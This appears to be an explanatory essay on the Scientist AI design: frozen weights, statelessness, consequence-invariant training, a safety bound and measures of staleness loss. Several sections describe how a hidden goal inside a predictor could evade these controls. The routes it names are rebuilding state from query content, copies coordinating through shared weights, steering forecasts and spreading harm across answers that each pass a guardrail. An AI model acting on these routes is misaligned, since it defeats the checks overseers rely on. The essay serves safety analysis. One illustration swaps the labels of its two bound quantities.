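# Frozen weights and no memory in scientific AI: what they cost as evidence accumulates, and what adding state back gives up

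## How a frozen, memoryless predictor answers scientific questions

Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence system that estimates how probable a statement is, given some evidence, and pursues no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio leads the work at the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlines the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of its central part, a question-answering neural network called the Predictor. The researchers worry about hidden agency, which is goal-directed behaviour inside a trained network that its designers did not specify and may not see in its answers. Two of the design's restrictions give a hidden plan fewer ways to carry over from one answer to another. The network's weights (the numerical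 parameters that training adjusts) stay fixed between training runs, and the network keeps no record of the questions people have already asked it.

If an assay result from March bears on a question asked in April, a predictor with fixed weights and no memory will answer as if nobody had run the assay, unless someone supplies the result. Anyone who runs such a system, or decides whether to trust it, needs to know how much accuracy this loses and how much safety each way of supplying the result would give up. Both depend on what the predictor is supposed to compute.

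### Updating on evidence

Bayesian inference is the standard account of how evidence should shift belief among rival theories. Each theory T starts with a prior probability, P₀(T), which is its weight before any data come in. The likelihood, P(Dₙ | T), is the probability of the n observations in a dataset Dₙ if T were true. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results for all the theories sum to one, and the outcome is the posterior:

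Pₙ(T) ∝ P₀(T) × P(Dₙ | T)

Suppose a chemist has two theories about a compound. Under theory A an assay comes out positive 80 per cent of the time, under theory B 40 per cent, and she starts with even odds. One positive result lifts A to 0.67, since 0.5 × 0.8 is twice 0.5 × 0.4. A second positive lifts it to 0.80. Then a negative result arrives and A falls back to 0.57. (The same three results in any other order also end at 0.57.) Having reached 0.80, the chemist could have burned the notebook pages for the first two assays and still handled the third correctly, so long as she remembered the 0.80 and each theory treats the results as independent. The posterior after n observations serves as the prior for observation n+1:

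Pₙ₊₁(T) ∝ Pₙ(T) × P(xₙ₊₁ | T, Dₙ)

This makes the inference cumulative. The remembered 0.80 is a piece of state, meaning anything that lets earlier events change a system's later answers.

To predict the next assay, the chemist averages the two theories' predictions, weighting each by the theory's posterior probability. After the two positives, the probability of another positive is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. After the negative result, it falls to about 0.63. A predictor whose training ended with the second assay still predicts 0.72.

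Real theories do not start out equally probable. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable, and it catches up only if it makes the observed data about a thousand times more probable than its rival does. The number of bits depends on the language used to write the theories, and they leave open how to choose that language.

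### Theories, simulations and a network that answers

The calculation can be done by hand for two theories, but nobody can list every theory that could be written down, let alone sum over them all. The 2025 design splits the problem between two components. A theory sampler (the "world model" in the paper) proposes theories in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference network (the "inference machine") takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and gives the probability of Y, averaged over the plausible theories.

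A theory here is a causal model, meaning a set of statements about the world and a record of which ones directly cause which. To build the sampler, the paper suggests methods such as generative flow networks, which train a generator to produce objects in proportion to a score. Here the score is a theory's prior times its likelihood, which can be computed for one theory without knowing the total over all the others. Training also needs no collection of correct theories to imitate. The main weakness is search, because the sampler finds a high-scoring theory by trying it or by extrapolating from similar ones. The paper compares this to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, the system would also score every theory that human scientists have already proposed, though it may still miss a good theory that nobody has thought of.

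Answering questions is hard even with the right theory. Computing the probability of wet grass given rain is easy, but computing the probability of rain given wet grass means summing over the sprinkler, the snow and everything else that might have wetted the lawn, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible causes. The inference network approximates that sum. In the simplest version of its training, the sampler draws a theory, a simulation generates a small world in which that theory holds, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights on questions about that world, then repeats these steps with another theory. Because the sampler draws theories in proportion to their posterior probability, a network that fits all the examples learns to give the answer averaged over theories, as the chemist did with her 0.72.

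This is amortized inference. The developers spend the compute for the sum once, in training, and each later answer takes little. Alternatives such as Markov chain Monte Carlo methods run a new random search for every question, which can be slow and can miss whole regions of the space. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go. Its nine rules fit on a page of code, but strong play took large networks trained on games generated from those rules.

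Because the data is simulated, they conclude that for the inference network "scaling is only limited by computation, not by data". This holds only for the gap between the network's answers and the posterior. Simulated assays add no evidence about the compound. If the sampler draws theories A and B in the ratio 80 to 20, another million simulated results will not change that ratio. More computing power brings the network closer to Pₙ but never moves it to Pₙ₊₁. They also say that only more or better data would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

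Amortization lets the network answer with little compute, but it also makes beliefs harder to update. The chemist's belief was a single number, so she could account for a new result with one multiplication. In the inference network, the same belief is spread through the weights along with everything else, so there is no 0.80 to find and multiply.

The two components also depend on each other. At scale, exact likelihoods take too much computation, so the sampler would get approximate ones from the inference network. Theories whose consequences are hard to work out will therefore tend to score too low. The paper accepts this bias and notes that it resembles ordinary scientific practice. The equations of quantum physics are more general than the approximations used in chemistry, but for large molecules only the approximations give usable predictions.

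### The 2026 version

LawZero published the predictor paper on 2 July 2026, and the current text carries the date 14 July. It narrows the subject to the question-answering component. The Predictor, written Q, takes a query made up of a context x and a statement y, both of them built from sentences that are either true or false. Its answer, Q(y | x), approximates the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

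Training minimizes a loss that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. It is also consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards or selects a version of the Predictor for the effects of its deployed answers.

Dₙ has a stricter standard for observations than the chemist's notebook. A step called contextualization marks each record as either a fact or a communication act. Facts are direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements. Communication acts are recorded with their source, venue and date. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records that the society made the claim, and the Predictor estimates whether it is true as a separate, unobserved variable. Most ordinary sources, including communicated scientific theories, count as communication acts by default. A published conclusion is therefore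 evidence that someone asserted it, while its truth remains an open question on which other records provide evidence.

An Explainer now replaces the sampler of whole theories. It is a generative network that proposes a few unobserved statements relevant to the query, and the Predictor then assigns probabilities to them. The Predictor can answer in a single pass or average its answer over several sets of proposed statements, which takes more computation but should be more coherent. If the query is a mathematical conjecture, for instance, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and a good sketch can justify more confidence than the Predictor's first guess. The Explainer is meant to save computation, and it doesn't determine how likely a statement is to be true, since all the probabilities come from Q.

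Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, surrounds the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, assigns actions such as searching or using tools to this separate, auditable code. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold's guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It blocks the answer if release would raise the log-odds of H by a set threshold α or more. With an illustrative α of 0.1, it would block any answer that raised the odds of the harm by about 10.5 per cent or more. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

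### How far the project has got

Scientist AI is still a proposal, which the 2026 paper develops through definitions, theorems and informal arguments. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Its accuracy argument holds in the limit of ample data and computation. The argument also depends on assumptions about how well a network will learn the meaning of factual statements in fields where most of its training records are things people said. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to test those assumptions empirically in any concrete implementation. The 2025 paper reports that the inference methods used for sampling had so far handled only domain-specific theories, short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate. Whether the methods scale was an open question.

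In the short term, the group's published plans were to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail. The full design calls for training from scratch, because a model that first learned to imitate human text may have picked up human drives. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, a report on LawZero's launch, Bengio wanted to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The report put the initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, from philanthropic backers. Either sum is small compared with what the leading laboratories spend, which matters because the system would need a complete training run every time its dataset grew.

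### Stateless and frozen

The words "stateless" and "frozen" are easy to run together, and they describe different things. Bengio and colleagues define the first in a footnote to their definition of the Predictor. A predictor is stateless if its output depends only on the current query, and on no internal record of queries that it evaluated earlier in deployment. It has "no writable memory that persists across query evaluations". Ask it on Monday whether a compound inhibits some enzyme and on Friday whether the compound is toxic, and Friday's answer is the one it would have given had Monday's question never come. (Two answers to the same query may differ slightly when the Predictor averages over randomly drawn explanations. That is sampling noise, and no trace of the first answer enters the second.)

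Frozen weights do not change between the end of one training run and the start of the next. Bengio and colleagues hold the dataset fixed during each run. If the consequences of a deployed answer become known, they may enter a later run only as ordinary records in a larger dataset. A retraining round is a complete training run on an enlarged dataset, and it produces a new version whose weights stay frozen until the next round.

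Frozen weights and statelessness are separate properties, and a system can have either one alone. A chatbot that saves notes about its users and reads them back in later conversations is not stateless, even if its weights are frozen. A weather network that engineers refit every hour to the latest station readings does not have frozen weights, but it is stateless, because each forecast depends only on the current input and weights and the network keeps no record of earlier requests. If the engineers also refitted it to users' requests, the weights would become a record of past queries and the network would fail the footnote's test for statelessness.

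The Predictor has frozen weights and no memory. Its weights don't reflect anything discovered since its last training run, and it keeps no record of its own earlier use. The first limitation is more obvious to a scientist waiting on the March assay, but the second also hinders a long investigation, because the Predictor cannot build on an intermediate conclusion it reached an hour ago.

### Where new evidence can sit

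There are four places to put a new result, and the 2026 design treats them differently.

| Place | How the evidence gets there | Status in the 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retraining round on an enlarged dataset | Allowed between versions, never during use |
| Query | A user or the scaffold writes it into the context x | Allowed, within a limit on query length |
| External corpus | The scaffold searches papers or measurements at question time and copies what it finds into x | Allowed, once the documents have gone through contextualization |
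| Notes the system writes itself | The system stores its own conclusions and reads them back later | Ruled out for the Predictor; the scaffold may keep a history of queries |

In the ideal case, the first two places are interchangeable, because the formula P₀(y | x, Dₙ) conditions on both the context and the dataset. If we move the chemist's negative result from the context to the dataset, the exact posterior still gives 0.63 for the next assay, unless the selection of that result for the dataset is itself informative. A real network only approximates the formula, and does so better for some contexts than for others.

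A paper stored in the corpus affects an answer only if the scaffold finds it and puts it into the context, x. Between retraining rounds, new evidence can therefore reach the predictor only through x. Bengio and colleagues permit tool use only when it reduces approximation error on the current query, and the results may serve only as information to condition on. If a learned component chooses which searches to run, it should be judged by improvement in the training objective, not by any effect in the world. The corpus also has to be read-only for the system, because a corpus to which the system can add its own documents is the fourth place for storage rather than the third.

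The footnote on statelessness applies to the Predictor, not the scaffold, so a system can meet the definition and still keep notes for itself. A scaffold could save every answer and paste them all into the next query. Each call to Q would still depend only on its current query, but the system as a whole would retain every answer. The design already has a mild form of this, since the context that the guardrail uses may include a history of past queries. Such a log is stored in code and files that an auditor can read, unlike memory inside a network.

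In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out its answers and telling it what happened. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around a non-agentic Predictor may itself be agentic, and leaves the safety of such systems outside its scope. When a developer describes a scientific AI as stateless, it is worth checking whether that applies only to the network or also to the scaffold.

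## What protection against hidden agency the lack of state provides

The case for leaving memory out of a scientific predictor starts from a definition of an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described agency as having three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge, reasoning and the efficient use of memory. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they worry about, so removing any one should prevent most of those dangers. Scientist AI restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, for redundancy. Its only action is to compute probabilities, and its training aims to leave it without preferences. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, also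 describes limiting these two while pursuing intelligence.

A goal-directed system prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference among its classes, but it gains one if the developers give one class twice the weight in training. Such a preference is arbitrary, because the developers could equally have chosen the opposite one. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a goal-directed system needs "a persistent state to keep track of that choice". An agent typically also uses this state to store facts about itself and its surroundings, which it revises as observations arrive. This gives it situational awareness.

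Their design therefore treats each query as a call to a "fresh instance". Any part of the network that processes a long input step by step starts each query from the same initial state. This restriction no longer holds if someone feeds the system's answers and new observations into the next query.

### Five protections

Frozen weights, the lack of memory and the rules of training each protect against hidden agency in a different way, and a developer can lose one of these protections while keeping the others.

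1. No plan carries over from one query to the next. A scheme that takes ten steps has nowhere to note that four of them are done.
2. The system keeps no record of its own situation. It has no log of who has been asking, what they did with the answers, or whether anyone has begun to suspect an error.
3. Instances share no state. If a laboratory runs a thousand copies at once, no copy can leave a message for another.
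4. Training receives no signal from the consequences of the system's own answers. Nothing strengthens a tendency because it moved the world in some direction.
5. Answers are repeatable, so auditors can check them. Anyone with the weights and the query can run last month's answer again (with the same random seed, if the Predictor averaged over sampled explanations), and the version under test is the version in use.

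The lack of memory provides the first three protections. Repeatable answers also need frozen weights, since an auditor cannot replay an answer from a network that has since changed. Shared state has become a practical worry in 2026. Bengio's September post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks, and argues that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to communicate.

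The consequences of a model's outputs can influence training even if its weights are frozen during use. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a network, uses each for a month without changing its weights, and keeps the one whose forecasts were most accurate. That version may have been the most accurate because its forecasts nudged people into making them come true, in which case the developer has selected for that influence.

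### What a network without memory can still carry

A simple thermostat has no memory. A screw sets its target, and a metal strip that bends with the temperature turns the heating on or off. It still holds a room at 20 degrees all winter, because the room's temperature shows how far there is to go. The argument from persistent state therefore conflates two requirements. A goal must persist, but it can do so as a fixed setting. Progress toward the goal must also be recorded somewhere, but that can be in the world, as long as the system gets a reading of it.

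A neural network's weights can hold the fixed setting. They are themselves state, produced by training, and freezing them preserves whatever disposition training left behind. Bengio notes that an agent trained by trial and error for rewards "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming" after training ends. This shows that freezing the Predictor's weights would offer no protection if it acquired a goal in training, though not that it would acquire one, because its training has no such rewards.

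A network without memory has no private record of its progress through a plan. It cannot give a user an answer on Monday in order to exploit the resulting belief on Friday, unless Friday's query mentions Monday. It also cannot behave well for its first thousand queries and then change, because it keeps no count of them. But it can follow a standing rule, such as rating a certain class of experiment as safer than the evidence warrants whenever the subject comes up. Every copy has the same weights and so follows the same rule, which means the copies can act in concert without communicating.

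Bengio and colleagues had other reasons to think such rules unlikely. Hidden directives make a theory longer, and the prior penalizes length. Computing a long-term plan would also use capacity that the inference network needs for its predictions. The length penalty applies only to theories, so it does not cover a disposition that sits in the network's weights and in no theory. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues treat this case as a departure of the network from the posterior rather than a feature of the posterior. They say the remaining concern is an optimizer inside the weights that produces generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

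State can also enter through the query. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that a hidden agent could try to rebuild a persistent state from the bits of the question. A chemist who writes "compound 14, which you ranked first last week, has now gone to animal trials" tells the system that someone acted on its earlier answer. A plan with a handful of stages needs only two or three bits to mark which stage it has reached, and an ordinary research question contains far more. The remaining protection therefore depends on what people and software put into queries.

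### Whether a strong predictor can work out its own situation

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical online post, raises a more general version of this worry. It lists the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself among the project's "philosophically difficult claims". A system that predicts well has learned about computers, laboratories and AI companies, probably including published descriptions of its own design. From a query about compound 14, it could infer that it is a question-answering system, that chemists read its answers, and roughly what they will do next. It could infer this afresh for each query, without a stored record of its situation.

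Bengio and colleagues propose two precautions. The first is to leave any reference to the AI out of the query. Where that is impossible, the user can ask how probable an event is under the counterfactual assumption that the AI's answer has no influence on reality, perhaps because someone deletes it at once. They compare this to putting the system in a sandbox.

They acknowledge one of the stipulation's drawbacks. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the assumed scenario contradicts the training data outright, both parts of the ratio are zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, and a hidden agent could use that freedom. They propose having a second instance of the system judge whether releasing the answer would do harm, without altering the answer.

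A counterfactual answer, which assumes that nobody will read it, can also be wrong for the person who reads it. Suppose a predictor forecasts a reagent shortage, and laboratories that read the forecast stock up and cause one. A forecast that assumed no readers would have missed the effect of this stockpiling.

The counterfactual has a more serious weakness as a defence. It corrects the forecasts of an honest predictor, which answers the question as posed, but by assumption a network with a hidden goal does not always do so. If the network has inferred that chemists read its answers, telling it otherwise in the query gives it no reason to stop pursuing that goal.

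By 2026 the design had moved away from blindness altogether. The language in which Bengio and colleagues pose queries now includes statements about the Predictor's own released answers, and they require training to teach it what would follow from releasing a given answer. The software around the Predictor looks for a forecast q that stays correct after people have read it:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

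Here "do" marks an intervention, in which the scaffold sets the released value and the Predictor works out what follows. A reagent forecast may have two such values, a low one that reassures everybody and a high one that starts a rush. The scaffold chooses between them under explicit, audited rules. The network therefore has to know a lot about its own situation, and the safety argument depends on the network having no stake in the outcome.

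### The move to consequence-invariance

The main change between the two papers is that in 2026 Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on consequence-invariant training and call statelessness "a further mitigation against strategies that require a persistent state across queries". Under their informal rule, the training objective, the procedure that updates the weights and the choice among saved versions may not favour one predictor over another because of the effects of its deployed answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or wished for.

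Cutting off real feedback would not be enough to prevent hidden agency. Bengio (2025) explained why in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) He argued that even a system with no contact with the outside world during training could model the effects of biased predictions, for instance on engineers who might give it more computing power, and so find a way to reduce its future errors. He would therefore rule out anticipated as well as actual interaction with the world.

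The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training penalizes it for forecasts that differ from the posterior, never for the events it forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one option, splitting the training objective in two. One part fits the Predictor's beliefs about the past and about causal mechanisms to the dataset. The other trains its forecasts of the future on those beliefs, but blocks the learning signal from changing them, so the beliefs can't be adjusted to favor a convenient future.

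They also give a mathematical definition. Take all the possible worlds that the prior allows. A consequence shuffle, written σ, rearranges these worlds so that each one swaps its future for another while its past stays put, and every event keeps the prior probability it had. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle and every query, so that when two futures the prior cannot tell apart trade places, the answers trade places with them. The exact posterior passes, because it depends only on the prior and the dataset and the shuffles leave both alone. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail, since its errors are lopsided. The requirement therefore falls on the training process, which has to be as likely to move from Q to Q′ as from σQ to σQ′. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to test from a network's behaviour.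 They argue that rewarding outcomes would violate it, but leave the exact relation between the informal rule and the symmetry to future work.

### A predictor that could steer a random walk

Their worked example shows what the symmetry rules out and why a lack of memory cannot rule out the same thing. A whole number z moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that z will go up. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual chance of an upward step. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

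Suppose a predictor answers 3/4 whenever z is below 5 and 1/4 whenever z is above 5. Then z drifts to 5 and hovers there. The predictor has no memory and needs none, because each query states the current value of z. It behaves like the thermostat, and it would pass a test for statelessness.

Consequence-invariance fails it. Write b(z) for the predictor's bias, the amount by which its forecast of an upward step exceeds 1/2. Swapping up with down throughout the future is a shuffle that the prior cannot detect, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

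b(−z) = −b(z)

and b(0) must be zero. The predictor that aims for 5 has a bias of +1/4 at z = 3 and also at z = −3, where the symmetry demands −1/4. An invariant predictor may pull toward 5 from one side only if it pulls equally toward −5 on the other, so it cannot favour either.

Bengio and colleagues name two limits. First, a predictor that steers z toward zero from both sides has a symmetric bias, so it passes, although it controls the number as firmly as the predictor that aims for 5. Second, the protection depends on having symmetries that connect the outcome in question to equally probable alternatives. They call this dependence critical but do not analyse it. In the toy example, up and down are mirror images, but it is much less clear which symmetry connects a world in which the predictor's developer gets a larger budget with one in which it gets a smaller budget.

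Placing the requirement on training has a further limit. If the initial networks are not biased in either direction, symmetric training is exactly as likely to produce a predictor that steers toward 5 as one that steers toward −5. Training no longer selects for such predictors, but it could still produce one by chance.

### The safety bound

The central theorem of the 2026 work puts a ceiling on that chance. Fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering at all, by more than a threshold A_safe that the designers choose. Next, sort predictors into loss bands, groups whose training loss is nearly the same. Bengio and colleagues then define two quantities:

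- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band, among randomly initialized networks.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

Probability(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If dangerous networks make up at most one in a trillion of any band at the start (C_bad), and training increases their share of a band at most a thousandfold (R_shell), the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a billion. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity. The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell after training, and an average over bands cannot exceed the largest value in any of them. The only difficulty is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

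For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To let severe harm through, it would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio made the same point about Go in his talk. If one move in a hundred is good enough, random play finds a winning line of 100 moves with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

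These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot number is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. In a real network, errors come from shared features. A single mistaken feature, such as one that associates a calm tone with low risk, could produce thousands of misjudgements at once, making 10,000 errors about as likely as one. Their appendix allows for something like this, since harmful deviations can stop being rare if they line up with directions in which a network can change a great deal with little increase in loss.

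Go also gives reason to worry about C_bad. Go programs find winning lines, despite odds of 10⁻²⁰⁰, because their training rewards winning. Rarity among random networks gives no protection once a training signal favors the rare behavior, so the bound depends heavily on keeping consequences out of training. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such a signal, any enrichment has to come from accidental correlations between dangerousness and quantities the optimizer can detect, such as gradients and curvature. They suggest testing whether these quantities predict membership of a proxy dangerous set among networks of similar loss. Other tests, such as red teaming, could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim.

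A weaker result does not depend on the claim about enrichment. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the guarded posterior is safe, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. This gives no assurance about real networks, because their training always stops short of that limit.

Statelessness still matters to the bound, though the proof never mentions it. The theorem applies to predictors, which the paper defines as fixed functions from queries to probabilities. A network that rewrote its own notes would give different answers to the same query as its history grew, so it would not be one function with one loss, and the bound would not apply without further work. The bound would also need further work to cover several predictors acting on one another, a case that Bengio and colleagues leave open. It covers only a single training run, so each retrained version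 has its own chance of being dangerous, and recorded consequences of old answers can enter the next dataset.

A lack of memory makes the system less safe in one respect. The guardrail checks each answer separately against a threshold α, but harm can build up over many answers that each pass. With α at 0.1, fifty answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.09 would all pass. If the increases add, the total is 4.5, which multiplies the odds of the harm by about 90. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require the guarded system to stay within A_safe over its entire deployment, and they say that developers must check or assume this for each use. One way to meet this condition is a risk budget that each answer draws down. The Predictor has no memory, so the running total has to be stored in the scaffold, where an auditor can read it.

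## Measuring what is lost as evidence accumulates

Measuring what a frozen predictor has lost requires comparing its forecasts with those of a version that has the newer evidence. A common measure is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 and a forecast of 0.2 scores −1.61. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The staleness loss is the average amount by which the updated version outscores the frozen one.

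### What an update is worth

Let Dₙ be the dataset from the last training run, E the evidence gathered since, and Y the answer to some question, such as whether the next assay comes out positive. Assume that the frozen and updated predictors are both exact Bayesians. If the new evidence turns out to be e and the answer y, the update improves the score by

ln [P(y | Dₙ, e) / P(y | Dₙ)]

Once e is known, each answer y has probability P(y | Dₙ, e), so the average improvement is

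Σ P(y | Dₙ, e) ln [P(y | Dₙ, e) / P(y | Dₙ)], summed over y

This is never negative, and it is zero only if e leaves the forecast unchanged. Nobody knows e in advance, so we average again over the values it might take, each with probability P(e | Dₙ). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(e | Dₙ) then gives

I(Y; E | Dₙ) = Σ P(y, e | Dₙ) ln [P(y, e | Dₙ) / (P(y | Dₙ) P(e | Dₙ))], summed over y and e

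This loss is the mutual information between the answer and the new data, given the old data. It measures how much the new data would reduce the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the old data. A frozen predictor therefore loses nothing on a question by missing new evidence unrelated to it, however much there is.

The identity is well known, and *On Experiments* (2025) derives it briefly for a general experiment. *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) uses the same quantity to describe how an estimate worsens as the data behind it gets older. Processing data, for instance by rounding it, should never make it more useful for prediction. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) proves that the log score gives the only measure of benefit, up to a constant factor, that always obeys this rule, which is a reason to prefer the log score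 to other scores.

In the chemist's example, a positive result has probability 0.8 under theory A and 0.4 under theory B. Suppose that the predictor's training ended before the first assay, when the two theories were equally likely. Its forecast for every later assay is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Other laboratories then repeat the assay until they know which theory is true. If it is A, the updated forecast is 0.8, and the frozen predictor loses

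0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092 nats per prediction

If it is B, the updated forecast is 0.4 and the loss is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081 nats per prediction

The average, 0.086 nats, is the most that evidence about these two theories can be expected to add to one forecast. A single assay adds only about 0.014 nats to the next forecast. Because the assay is noisy, even a predictor that knew the true theory would lose 0.59 nats per prediction. Staleness therefore accounts for only about 13 per cent of the frozen predictor's total loss of 0.67. But that part of the loss recurs with each prediction and comes to 8.6 nats over 100 assays, so the updated forecasts typically gave the actual run of results a probability about 5,600 times higher than the frozen forecasts did.

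These are averages, and a single update can make predictions worse. If B is true and the first assay is positive, a predictor that updates on it moves from 0.6 to 0.67, further from the correct 0.4. It then does worse than the frozen predictor by 0.067 nats per prediction until more results arrive.

Most studies of real models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which can miss the loss. If A is true, the frozen forecast of 0.6 and the updated forecast of 0.8 both count as "positive", so both predictors are right 80 per cent of the time and accuracy shows no loss. If B is true, accuracy does show the loss, because the frozen predictor is right 40 per cent of the time and the updated one 60 per cent.

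### Three kinds of loss

The simplest loss comes from missing facts. Suppose a compound failed a toxicity test in May, after the last training run, and the frozen predictor gives that failure a probability of 0.05. Its log loss on that question is 3.0 nats, so the score reveals the missing fact as soon as somebody asks about it.

A predictor can also have outdated odds on theories it already covers, as with A and B. This can't be detected from a single answer. Across assays, the standard deviation of the difference between the two predictors' scores is four or five times the average difference, so it takes roughly 75 to 100 outcomes before the average is two standard errors above zero.

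A loss is hardest to detect when the predictor has never proposed the correct theory. Suppose the compound behaves as A says at room temperature but breaks down when heated. As long as every laboratory runs the assay at room temperature, a predictor that relies on A scores as well as possible. The problem shows up only when the first heated assay comes out negative, which lowers the predictor's log score by 1.6 nats. Comparing a frozen version with an updated one would not have helped, since neither had the right theory.

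Updating can even make predictions worse in this case. Suppose the true rate of positives is 0.6 and the predictor has only theories A and B. The frozen forecast of 0.6 happens to be correct. As results accumulate, the updated predictor settles on B, which fits a 60–40 mix of positives and negatives slightly better than A does, and its forecast of 0.4 raises its average loss by 0.081 nats per prediction. An updated version that keeps predicting worse than a frozen one may therefore lack the true theory. A second check needs only one version and compares its actual loss with the loss its forecasts imply. A forecast of 0.4 implies an average loss of 0.67 nats, but the actual average here would be 0.75. A loss that stays above the implied level means that the predictor is overconfident or that its theories are wrong.

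Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be wrong if there is too little data or the model class leaves out the truth. Their safety guarantees are relative to that posterior, and their theorems don't establish whether there is enough data for it to reflect a given hazard. A frozen Predictor that missed the toxicity result would also give the guardrail too low an estimate of the danger of an answer recommending the compound.

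### Accuracy before and after the training cutoff

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period. According to the review in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, making a model larger does not fix the decline, and further training on newer text fixes only part of it.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tests forecasting with 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 per cent at the start of the period to 50.7 per cent at the end, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4 per cent a year up to its training cutoff (the date at which its training data end) and by about 19 per cent a year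 afterwards. Most models' accuracy declined even when they were given the article containing the answer, which Dai and colleagues attribute to outdated internal representations. *TiEBe* (2025) measures missing facts alone by testing recall of notable world events. Accuracy was stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, which most models also refused to answer questions about more often.

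The evidence on science is more recent and more mixed. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 17,429 questions from 4,760 advances in eight fields, published between January 2024 and March 2026. Four of their six models had cutoffs late enough to compare accuracy on advances from before and after the cutoff. On multiple-choice questions about which method made an advance possible, these four were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate for advances after the cutoff. GPT-5.4, the best of them, scored 79.2 per cent on later advances, 3.8 points lower than on earlier ones. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, all six models scored between 45 and 53 per cent on later advances, and the four scored about the same on earlier ones.

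The models were close to guessing on the yes-or-no questions even for advances within their training period. They had retained little of the evidence to begin with, so they lost little by missing newer results. Scientist AI is supposed to absorb the evidence and would lose more if frozen, so these results don't show that freezing does little harm.

Another experiment in the same paper measures the staleness loss more directly. Wu and colleagues gave the models web search on 500 of the advances, first limited to pages from before the cutoff and then unrestricted. When GPT-5.4 had to date advances from after its cutoff, the older pages raised its score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44. Unrestricted search could also find the paper reporting the advance, however, so 0.44 is better read as an upper limit on the loss.

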